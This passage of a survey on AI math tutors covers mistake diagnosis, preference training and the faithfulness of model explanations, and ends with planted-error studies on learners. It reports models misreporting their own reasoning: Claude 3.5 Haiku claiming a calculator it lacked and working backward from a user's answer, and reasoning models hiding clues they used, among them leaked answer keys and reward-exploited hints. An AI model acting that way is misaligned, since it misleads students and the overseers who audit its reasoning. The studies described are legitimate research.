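Daheim and colleagues tried several kinds of verdict. The shortest was a category, such as "careless" or "misinterpret". Another was a written description of the first wrong step. They also used an algorithm that matches the student's steps, in order, with the most similar steps of a worked solution and lists any that are missing or extra.

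Teachers then rated replies by GPT-3.5 in 40 conversations. They judged 37.5% of the replies correct when the model had no verdict, 62.5% when it had a written description and 60.0% when it had the matched steps. A category alone lowered the figure to 22.5%. The written description also raised the share of replies that pointed out the root of the mistake from 30.0% to 57.5%.

This was a small test of a model that is now obsolete, and the increase from 37.5% to 62.5% is ten more conversations out of 40. The raters also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.25 for correctness). They judged 45% of the human teachers' replies to be correct, which suggests that the question about correctness was hard to answer.

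In some cases, replies were correct more often when the description was right. When Llama 3 70B wrote the descriptions, 71.4% of replies were correct if the description was right and 33.3% if it was wrong. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, 62.5% of replies were correct either way.

A worked solution helped more with detecting a mistake than with locating it. Giving GPT-3.5 a worked solution raised its F1 score for deciding whether the student was right from 0.59 to 0.97. Its score for finding the first wrong step rose only from 0.42 to 0.61.

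Srivatsa and colleagues suggest this may be because the worked solution doesn't follow the student's method. In one of their examples, a space station has 72 rooms in three identical sections. Each section has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the student has to find how many kitchens the station has. The worked solution divides 72 by 3 to get 24, subtracts 12 and 7 to get 5, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student correctly sets up 3(19 + x) = 72 and solves it to get x = 5, but then gives 5 as the answer, which is the number of kitchens in one section rather than the whole station.

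They therefore had the model rewrite the student's solution first, changing only what was needed to make it correct. In the space station example, the rewritten version keeps the student's equation and adds 3 × 5 = 15 at the end. The model then compared the rewritten version with the original to find the mistake.

On a set of harder, competition-style problems, Llama 3.1 405B located the first mistake in 24.1% of solutions without help, 39.5% when given a worked solution, and 47.9% when given a corrected version of the student's solution. On the school problems, the corrected version added less, raising the score from 62.4% with a worked solution to 64.8%. The best result on the harder set was 51.1%, from Google's tutoring model LearnLM-1.5-Pro, so even with this help the models missed the first mistake in about half of the solutions.

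The method can also make results worse. On the school problems, the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 45.0% without help to 19.1% with its own corrections, which is close to guessing. In one problem, the correct answer was that Matt was 65. Qwen left the student's mistake in place and worked out that x = 30, then a few lines later invented a step to reach x = 65.

A second model can also review the feedback before the student sees it. Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verification Hurts* with the same 516 logic proofs, measuring how often a simulated student chose the optimal next step after feedback. With GPT-4.1, the student did so 61.2% of the time when the tutor had the full expert step, and 75.4% of the time when a reviewer with that same information had first seen a less informed tutor's feedback. With DeepSeek-R1, the reviewer did worse than the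 fully informed tutor, at 79.8% compared with 84.3%.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that review helps weak feedback and harms reliable feedback. The DeepSeek result supports a narrower conclusion, because the reviewer was checking feedback from the less informed tutor, which had scored 76.6%, rather than the feedback that scored 84.3%. The review therefore improved on what it started with. When the reviewer checked the better-informed tutor's feedback, only DeepSeek gained, by about 4 points, and the other models stayed level or got worse. Software that checks the mathematics by fixed rules avoids the need for a second model, but only for work it can read.

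### Training on better and worse replies

Developers can also train a model to respond to mistakes more accurately. Petukhova and colleagues did this in two stages. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good tutoring by predicting the tutor's next reply, word by word, in many conversations.

The second stage, *preference optimisation*, uses pairs of replies to the same student, one better and one worse. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 write good replies to wrong solutions, then had GPT-4.1 spoil each one in a particular way, for instance by adding a factual error or giving away the answer. This produced 29,390 pairs. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one by reducing the quantity

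−*w* × log σ(β(*g* − *b*)).

Here *g* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the better reply has become since the start of this stage, and *b* is the same quantity for the worse reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The weight *w* is 1 for most kinds of fault but 0.5 for unclear wording, because many of the supposedly unclear replies were just as good as the originals.

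They also varied each model's input: the dialogue alone, the dialogue with a flag saying whether the student's solution was correct, the dialogue with a verified solution, or all three. GPT-5 then judged the factual accuracy of 1,000 replies from each model. The first table shows the models that Petukhova and colleagues did not train, including the tutoring models SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B.

| Model | All replies sound | Student wrong | Student right |
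|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38.1% | 15.9% | 58.5% |
| SocraticLM | 50.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| TutorRL-7B | 39.8% | 33.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.7% | 3.1% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 2.1% | 24.4% |

The second table gives the percentage of sound replies after training. In each cell, the first figure was measured after supervised fine-tuning and the second after preference optimisation.

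| Model | Added to the dialogue | All replies | Student wrong | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 43.1 → 32.9 | 24.0 → 24.6 | 60.7 → 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Flag | 56.1 → 58.3 | 35.9 → 39.0 | 74.6 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Solution | 48.6 → 53.2 | 28.0 → 40.1 | 67.6 → 65.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 55.7 → 56.0 | 33.8 → 35.9 | 75.8 → 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 46.3 → 48.4 | 21.5 → 42.2 | 69.1 → 54.1 |
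| Qwen3-8B | Flag | 55.6 → 39.2 | 35.9 → 28.4 | 73.7 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Solution | 49.7 → 51.5 | 26.5 → 38.8 | 71.0 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Both | 59.7 → 60.1 | 39.7 → 42.6 | 78.1 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, extra pairs | Both | 70.1 (final) | 57.0 (final) | 82.2 (final) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Both | 84.4 → 66.7 | 75.6 → 70.6 | 92.5 → 63.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought large gains. Afterward, the one-word flag helped both Qwen models more than a full verified solution did. This fits the evidence from logic and word problems that a model can be given the correct solution and still misjudge the student's.

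Preference optimisation improved replies to wrong solutions in seven of nine comparisons but worsened replies to correct solutions in eight, excluding the run with extra preference pairs. The original preference pairs all came from wrong solutions, so this stage may have trained the models to point out mistakes even when there were none. A tutor trained this way would miss fewer mistakes but make more false statements to students who were right.

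Many of the remaining failures were context errors, in which the model miscopied a number from the problem or the student's work. Petukhova and colleagues made 20,000 more pairs by changing numbers in good replies, then repeated the second stage. The share of Qwen3-8B's replies with no factual fault rose from 60.1% to 70.1%.

GPT-5's score of 96.2% is harder to interpret because GPT-5 was also the judge. Petukhova and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own replies, though they think it may also be very accurate. GPT-5 also judged whether its factually sound replies made clear what to do next, and approved 76.2% of them. Another automatic evaluator approved only 20.5% of the same replies.

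In a small test, human judges preferred the final Qwen3-8B model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons on 35 dialogues, most often because GPT-5 gave away the answer. This makes the smaller model a reasonable competitor as a teacher, but does not show that it is as accurate.

If a model produces the flag or the verified solution, its mistakes can pass into the reply, so Petukhova and colleagues describe their results with verified solutions as an upper bound. Some classroom tutors avoid this problem by using answer keys that people have prepared.

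### The risk of learning from students

Half of each tutoring conversation comes from someone who is still learning, so records of real tutoring may be less suitable for training a model than they look. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) tested what a model learns from each half. They trained copies of Vicuna, an early open model, on 648 dialogues about college biology, some to predict the student's turns and others to predict the tutor's.

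Before this training, the smaller Vicuna model answered 32.9% of questions correctly on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs. It scored 23.8% after training on the students' turns and 34.6% after training on the tutors' turns. (Sonkar and colleagues describe the student-trained model's fall as 15 points, but their figures give about 9.) On ARC, a test of school science questions, the student-trained model fell from 53.2% to 40.6%, while the tutor-trained model lost only about a point.

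Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so the model probably hadn't forgotten much. It may instead have learned to answer as a mistaken student would. Sonkar and colleagues tried to confine that habit by marking the students' turns in the training text. The TruthfulQA score recovered to 29.3% and the ARC score to 45.5%, but both were still below the original model's.

Developers who want only a tutor can avoid the problem by training the model to predict only the tutor's turns, as Petukhova and colleagues did. The model still receives the student's words as input, so it can learn to respond to them without learning to produce them. The problem is harder to avoid when the model must also imitate students, for example to test other tutors.

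## Adding 36 and 59: the reasoning a model reports and the reasoning it used

A student who gets a right answer from a tutor may still want to know how the tutor found it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it had got there, it replied that it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Schools teach this method, and the arithmetic is right. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the model, they found a different method, in which one path estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit.

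### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model produces each token by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of simple units called neurons. The researchers could record all of these numbers but found them hard to interpret, because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6.

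For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature pushed other features and the final answer up or down. They dropped the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand and drew what remained as a diagram. To find out what a feature did in arithmetic, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the ones that activated it. The diagram for 36 + 59 contained these two paths, among others.

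| Stage | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Look up the combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together settle the answer.

The diagram describes the second network, which only approximates Claude, so it is a hypothesis about how Claude works. To test it, the team reversed the activity of chosen features in Claude itself. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the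 pattern is not exact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers did not affect the last-digit path. The paths are therefore largely separate, unlike in the school method, where the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones.

The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside arithmetic. It was active when Claude worked out the year for a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

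Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own way of adding as training adjusted its internal connections. A model can therefore become good at both adding and explaining addition even if its explanations never describe how it adds.

As Claude's explanation implies, the model uses a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the diagram shows none of the carrying that the explanation describes. The explanation is correct and plausible but at least partly unfaithful, like the one from the tutor that recalls 16/64 = 1/4 and then describes a division.

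The study shows that this can happen with an ordinary sum, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes.

### Working backwards from a user's answer

Another case in the same study is more worrying for a tutor. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. In one run it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think it guessed.

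In another run, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The trace shows Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presenting that as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) To a reader, the solution would seem to calculate the answer from the cosine, but the model had worked backward from the user's answer.

When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. They also tried a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. It found the root and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. Two problems are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a tutor is most likely to build a solution around a student's answer when the mathematics is too hard for the tutor. If that answer is wrong, the student would receive a worked solution that seems to confirm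 it.

The diagram does not show why the model used the suggested answer, because the method does not trace what determines which parts of its input the model attends to.

### Hint tests

This kind of tracing requires access to the model's internals and a lot of labour. Most studies instead examine models from the outside. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

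A hint test is one such measure. The researcher asks a question and records the answer, then asks it again with a clue that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the clue probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the explanation mentions the clue, and calculates

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the clue) / (all answers the clue changed).

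Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Their clues included a pattern in the position of the right answers and an opinion from an authority figure. The models of the time followed such clues but did not mention them in their explanations.

Those models lacked the long reasoning training that came later. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of clue. When a clue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. When training rewarded a model for exploiting clues, the model exploited them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

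Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 300 questions from a broad knowledge test and 198 graduate-level science questions. The table shows the results for the five text clues.

| Clue | Answers changed | Acknowledged in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation", the model chose this option | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
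| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. The professor clue is the closest to a tutoring conversation, since students also cite teachers and textbooks to support wrong answers. In nearly half the cases where this clue changed the answer, the chain of thought contained no acknowledgment of its influence.

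These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the figures in the table, a model judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the clue. Young also used a looser method, which accepted any chain of thought that matched certain phrases about the clue and sent only the rest to judges. By that method, the rate for the professor clue was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The two methods treat a chain of thought differently when it mentions the professor but then argues for the option on other grounds.

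DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, against 39% in Anthropic's. The higher score does not show that the model became more honest, because the newer clues were more explicit, the judge's standard was probably broader, and the provider may have updated the model.

Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and that the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A verified solution in a tutor's input is a helpful hint, so if the pattern holds for tutors, they will often present the supplied solution as their own reasoning. This does little harm unless the solution is wrong, in which case it hides the source of the error.

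### Contradictions without planted clues

A hint test puts a model in an unusual situation, and models might explain themselves properly when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning about plain questions, using 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that reverse each other. For example, one question asks whether one film came out later than another, and the second swaps the films. Exactly one question in each pair has the answer yes.

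One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first wording and 63% to the reversed one. Each argument looks reasonable alone, so a student who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to suspect that the model's standard changes with the wording.

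Arcuschin and colleagues put each question to each model ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04%, when it could write only a short chain of thought, but it also declined to answer more often in that setting. With more room to reason, it answered more questions but sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no.

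All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging, but they cover only contradictions large enough to pass the filter. A model can also answer both questions consistently and still misreport how it reached its answers.

Some of the contradictions may have arisen because changing the wording changed which facts a model recalled, and the model may then have accurately reported its reasoning from them. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not established causation. Their best evidence against this explanation is the pairs in which a model used the same facts and changed only its argument, as Gemini did with the river. These made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs across models.

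The same study found a different kind of error in hard mathematics. One question from the Putnam competition for undergraduates asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer, only *n* = 1. For larger values of *n*, it tried a single set of numbers with *n* = 2, which did not work, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every other case, though the solution contained no such examination. In a separate chat, the model recognised the step as invalid.

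Whether this is unfaithful or just bad mathematics is debatable, but Arcuschin and colleagues call it unfaithful because the text presents a guess as a proof. A teacher or a program that checks formal proofs could catch the gap because it is visible on the page, whereas the account of 36 + 59 contains no mistake to catch. The shortcuts were less common in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same developer, and they clustered on certain problems. When the researchers reran problems that had produced a shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% overall.

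### When the chain of thought is hidden or summarised

Hint tests usually examine the full chain of thought, which a student may never see. Young searched both the chain of thought and the final reply for words connected with the hint. On average, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the replies.

| Model | Chain of thought | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
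| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful chains of thought in the main test, but its replies almost never mentioned the clue. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but much of it may simply come from the prompt, which told the models to choose one answer and did little to elicit an explanation of the choice. A tutor that has to explain its answer might disclose more.

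Some products show a summary, which reveals more than the reply alone but less than the full text. These figures show how much a short version can leave out, though they do not measure summaries. Even an accurate summary of an unfaithful chain of thought is unfaithful, because it cannot restore what the chain of thought omitted. The summary may also add errors. In a related setting, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model putting a technical analysis of another program into plain words can drop, overstate or invent causes.

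A student who opens a panel labelled "reasoning" may be reading a summary of a text that was itself incomplete. The panel is still useful for finding mistakes, because an invalid step in the summary shows the student that something is wrong. But a summary without errors is only weak evidence that the model worked in the way described.

### Whether a tutor's explanations need to be faithful

There is a good argument that little of this matters for teaching. A pupil who asks how to add 36 and 59 wants a method that works on the next sum, and carrying does. A faithful account of the model's reasoning, "It's about 92 and it ends in 5", would help only a pupil who can already estimate the sum to within a few units. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" for an account of why an answer is correct, which need not be an account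 of why the model gave it. Textbooks offer only explanations of this kind, and readers don't expect them to describe how the author first solved the problem.

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar proposal for decisions in general. They suggest that people weigh a model's explanation on its merits as an argument, which may reveal assumptions or alternatives they had missed. But they also hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". For a tutor, these positions are compatible because they apply to different uses of the explanation. A pupil can use the carrying method because it is sound arithmetic, even if the tutor added the numbers another way, but a teacher who concludes from the explanation that the tutor can carry is relying on it to be faithful.

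Marking is one of several ordinary tasks that depend on claims about the reasoning a model used. Suppose a tutor takes two points off a proof because of the student's hesitant wording, but writes that the third line lacks a justification. The line may well need a justification, but a student who adds one and resubmits the proof in the same wording may get the same mark, and a student who wants to appeal will argue about the wrong thing.

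A wrong answer key creates a similar problem. If the key gives 12 but the correct answer is 15, a tutor that relies on the key may construct a solution that reaches 12, much as Claude constructed a cosine to reach 4. In a faithful reply, the tutor would state that the answer came from the key, so the student or teacher would know to check the key. Otherwise, they have to find the error in a derivation constructed only to reach 12.

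Misreported reasoning matters most to a teacher who audits a tutor, because no teacher can test every problem. As with 16/64, a model's explanation is a reason to expect success on similar problems only if the model used the method described. The two-path procedure gives 95 for 36 + 59, but that is little evidence that it would work for six-digit numbers.

A tutor could avoid part of the problem by describing the arithmetic instead of its own reasoning. A student can check "You can add the ones and carry the 1" but not "I added the ones and carried the 1." This rewording doesn't work for a mark, because the student is asking why the tutor gave it.

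People use explanations to judge reliability. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on its answer. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. In a later experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but an unfaithful explanation can still be consistent.

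These participants answered factual questions, and the experiment varied whether they saw an explanation, not whether it was faithful. There appears to be no direct evidence on how unfaithful explanations affect learners. Such a study would be hard to design, because students who read the same text about carrying should learn the same arithmetic from it, whatever produced the text. A difference could appear only later, for example in whether they trusted the tutor on a problem where its real method fails.

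### Predicting a model from its explanations

If an explanation reflects how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, partly because planted hints mislead newer models less often, so tests that rely on such hints have less to measure.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a description of a similar patient who differs in one or two details, and predicts what the first model will decide. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *B* its accuracy with it, the measure is

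(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

This score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that comes from the explanation. If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, for example, the gain is 8 of a possible 25 points, or 32%. A score of 0 means that the explanation did not help, and a negative score means that it lowered accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, which is good evidence that explanations are informative, but the scores were only 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%, whereas a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

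Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictor models got the next case wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15% across models, with 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

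Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so the researchers substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information that only the model itself has, but another model's reasoning about the same case provided roughly nine-tenths of their predictive value.

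The cases were yes-or-no decisions about people described by a list of attributes. Scores ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, which is too wide a range to give a figure for tutoring. The method would be easy to apply to tutoring, though. A teacher could read the tutor's reasons for accepting one student's solution, predict whether it will accept a slightly different one, and count how often the predictions are correct.

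### Making explanations more faithful

A model that answers first and explains afterwards can invent a justification that fits its answer. One remedy is to have it write the explanation from a record of its reasoning. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) had a model first write a compact record of its intermediate decisions. They then asked it for the answer and the explanation separately, showing it the record each time but not the other output.

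They tested this on tasks with known rules. In one, the model had to multiply eight numbers by fixed weights, add the results and answer 1 if the total was positive and 0 otherwise. Llama 3 8B's explanation led to the same answer as its separate reply 63.0% of the time without the record and 96.5% with it. For Phi-4, agreement rose from 47.0%, about the rate expected by chance, to 99.5%.

An answer and its explanation can agree and both be wrong. With the record, the accuracy of Llama's answers rose from 64.0% to 89.0%, but the accuracy of its explanations fell from 99.0% to 87.5%, probably because a mistake in the record now affected both. The models were also small, and Cahlik and colleagues had trained them for these tasks. In a commercial tutor, the natural record is the chain of thought, but in hint tests the chain of thought leaves out causes of the answer.

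Developers can also train models to give more faithful explanations, though neither of the following results comes from tutoring. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a separate method to estimate which input word had most influenced a model's decision, then trained the model on one-word explanations built from those estimates. The model's explanations became more faithful on all three classification tasks tested, and there were signs of improvement on unfamiliar tasks and in longer explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a larger effect from Verbalization Fine-Tuning, which teaches a model to mention the clues it uses and reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%.

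When an explanation contains numbers, a program can check some of it. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes such an audit for learning analytics, the analysis of data about students. The explanation must break an estimate into parts that add up. For example, if it starts from a baseline score of 60, adds 8 for attendance, subtracts 3 for late homework and adds 1 that it leaves unexplained, the stated estimate must be 66. The audit also checks whether the factors named are the ones that mattered in the original prediction, and whether the recommended action follows from that prediction. This works because the original prediction comes with a breakdown to check the explanation against, which a chatbot's judgement of an essay lacks.

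Changing the input can test an explanation without such a breakdown. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a method that changes concepts in a question to find which ones most affect a model's answer, then compares those with the concepts the model's explanation mentions. A school could test a tutor in a similar way by submitting the same flawed solution with and without the sentence "My textbook gives this answer." If the tutor accepts the solution far more often with the sentence, but its explanations discuss only the algebra, the explanations have left out a cause of its decision.

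Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such checks work well on language models. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and even removing a comma can change the output. A model may also ignore the altered part and answer from what it learned in training. For a more careful test, the school could run each version twenty times and add a third version with a harmless extra sentence, such as "I did this one after lunch." If the tutor accepts the flawed solution 14 times with the textbook sentence, 5 times with the harmless one and 4 times with neither, chance and sensitivity to wording are unlikely to explain the difference. If the three counts are similar, the school has learned only that the textbook sentence made little difference to how the tutor judged this solution.

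## Planted errors: what wrong explanations do to learners

A tutor's error rate measures how often it is wrong, but not how its mistakes affect students. Suppose a tutor states that a 95% confidence interval contains 95% of the data. This is wrong because the interval estimates a quantity such as an average, and most of the data may lie outside it. One student may repeat the mistake in an exam, while another may check the textbook and understand the idea better for having caught the error.

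Two experiments from 2025 planted errors in tutors' replies to study how wrong explanations affect learners, and their results seem to disagree. In one, the errors roughly halved learners' scores on practice problems. In the other, learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than learners who got no feedback.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The participants, 177 college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site that resembled an online course. They could ask the chatbot anything, and they also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button under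 it, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account of the experiment published by Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

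Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the 15% probably understates how many noticed. The scores suggest that few recovered, though. Take the middle of each range, 27.5% and 63%, and suppose that the 15% who reported an error did as well as the group without errors. If *x* is the average score of everyone else, then

0.15 × 63 + 0.85 × *x* = 27.5,

which gives an *x* of about 21%. On the same assumptions, about three-quarters of learners would have to catch the error before the average came within ten points of the group without errors.

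Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, meaning that not every comparison relied on random assignment. People chose what to ask, so those who met errors may have relied on the chatbot more than others did. The team used causal inference methods to address this, and a gap of more than 30 points is hard to explain by such differences alone. However, the scores come from practice problems in the learning session, so they do not show how long the false ideas lasted.

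Participants had two main reasons for not checking. Some checked only when a reply conflicted with what they already knew, which works poorly for beginners who know little or have the wrong idea. Others were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew more than they did. Li attributes some of this trust to the chatbot's confident, fluent style. Participants who trusted it less reported errors correctly more often. To address these problems, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested shorter answers and stated uncertainty in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

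Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered scores most among women and among people with less prior knowledge of statistics. The finding about prior knowledge fits the reasons participants gave, but those reasons don't explain the difference between women and men.

Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability. A student who follows a wrong explanation and then fails the exercise may conclude that statistics is too hard. Li suggests that teachers avoid such chatbots when students are first learning a concept and introduce them later, for example when students revise for a test.

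### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) ran a *randomized trial*, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the conditions. They published their plan in advance and assigned 252 learners to four groups of about 63. Everyone worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives.

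Three of four groups received feedback written by a language model. All of the messages were accurate in the first group, half contained hallucinations in the second, and all contained hallucinations in the third. The other group received no feedback. Each lesson began and ended with the same two questions, and the learning gain was the average score after the lesson minus the average score before it.

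| Feedback | Significant gain from before to after | Gain compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | Yes | Significantly higher |
| Half wrong | No | No significant difference |
| All wrong | Yes | Significantly higher |
| None | No | |

The group whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than the group without feedback. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong. Steinbach and colleagues infer that people in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and perhaps thought harder about the mathematics as a result.

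The published abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. Steinbach and colleagues first write that the always-wrong group found it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but later that perceived usefulness declined as hallucinations increased. The second statement fits their argument better, since they use it to warn that learners' impressions can differ from what they learn. The first may therefore be a slip, but neither is safe to rely on.

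### Did noticing the errors cause the learning?

The extra time, the confusion and the low accuracy ratings are consistent with people noticing the errors and thinking harder. But the trial varied only the feedback, so it cannot show that thinking harder produced the gain. People may instead have stopped using the feedback and spent the time practising.

Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. If noticing errors produces learning, they should also have gained more from wrong feedback than other learners did, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to the gains. This is not strong evidence against the explanation, because the pre-test was also the measure of prior knowledge, and learners who start with high scores have less room to improve.

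Learners answered the same questions before and after the lesson, which makes their gains harder to interpret. A learner can improve on a familiar question by remembering the answer, without being able to solve a new one. Every group saw the questions twice, so repetition alone cannot explain why the always-wrong group beat the group without feedback. Repetition could still have contributed, because people who spent longer on a lesson had more time to work out those particular questions.

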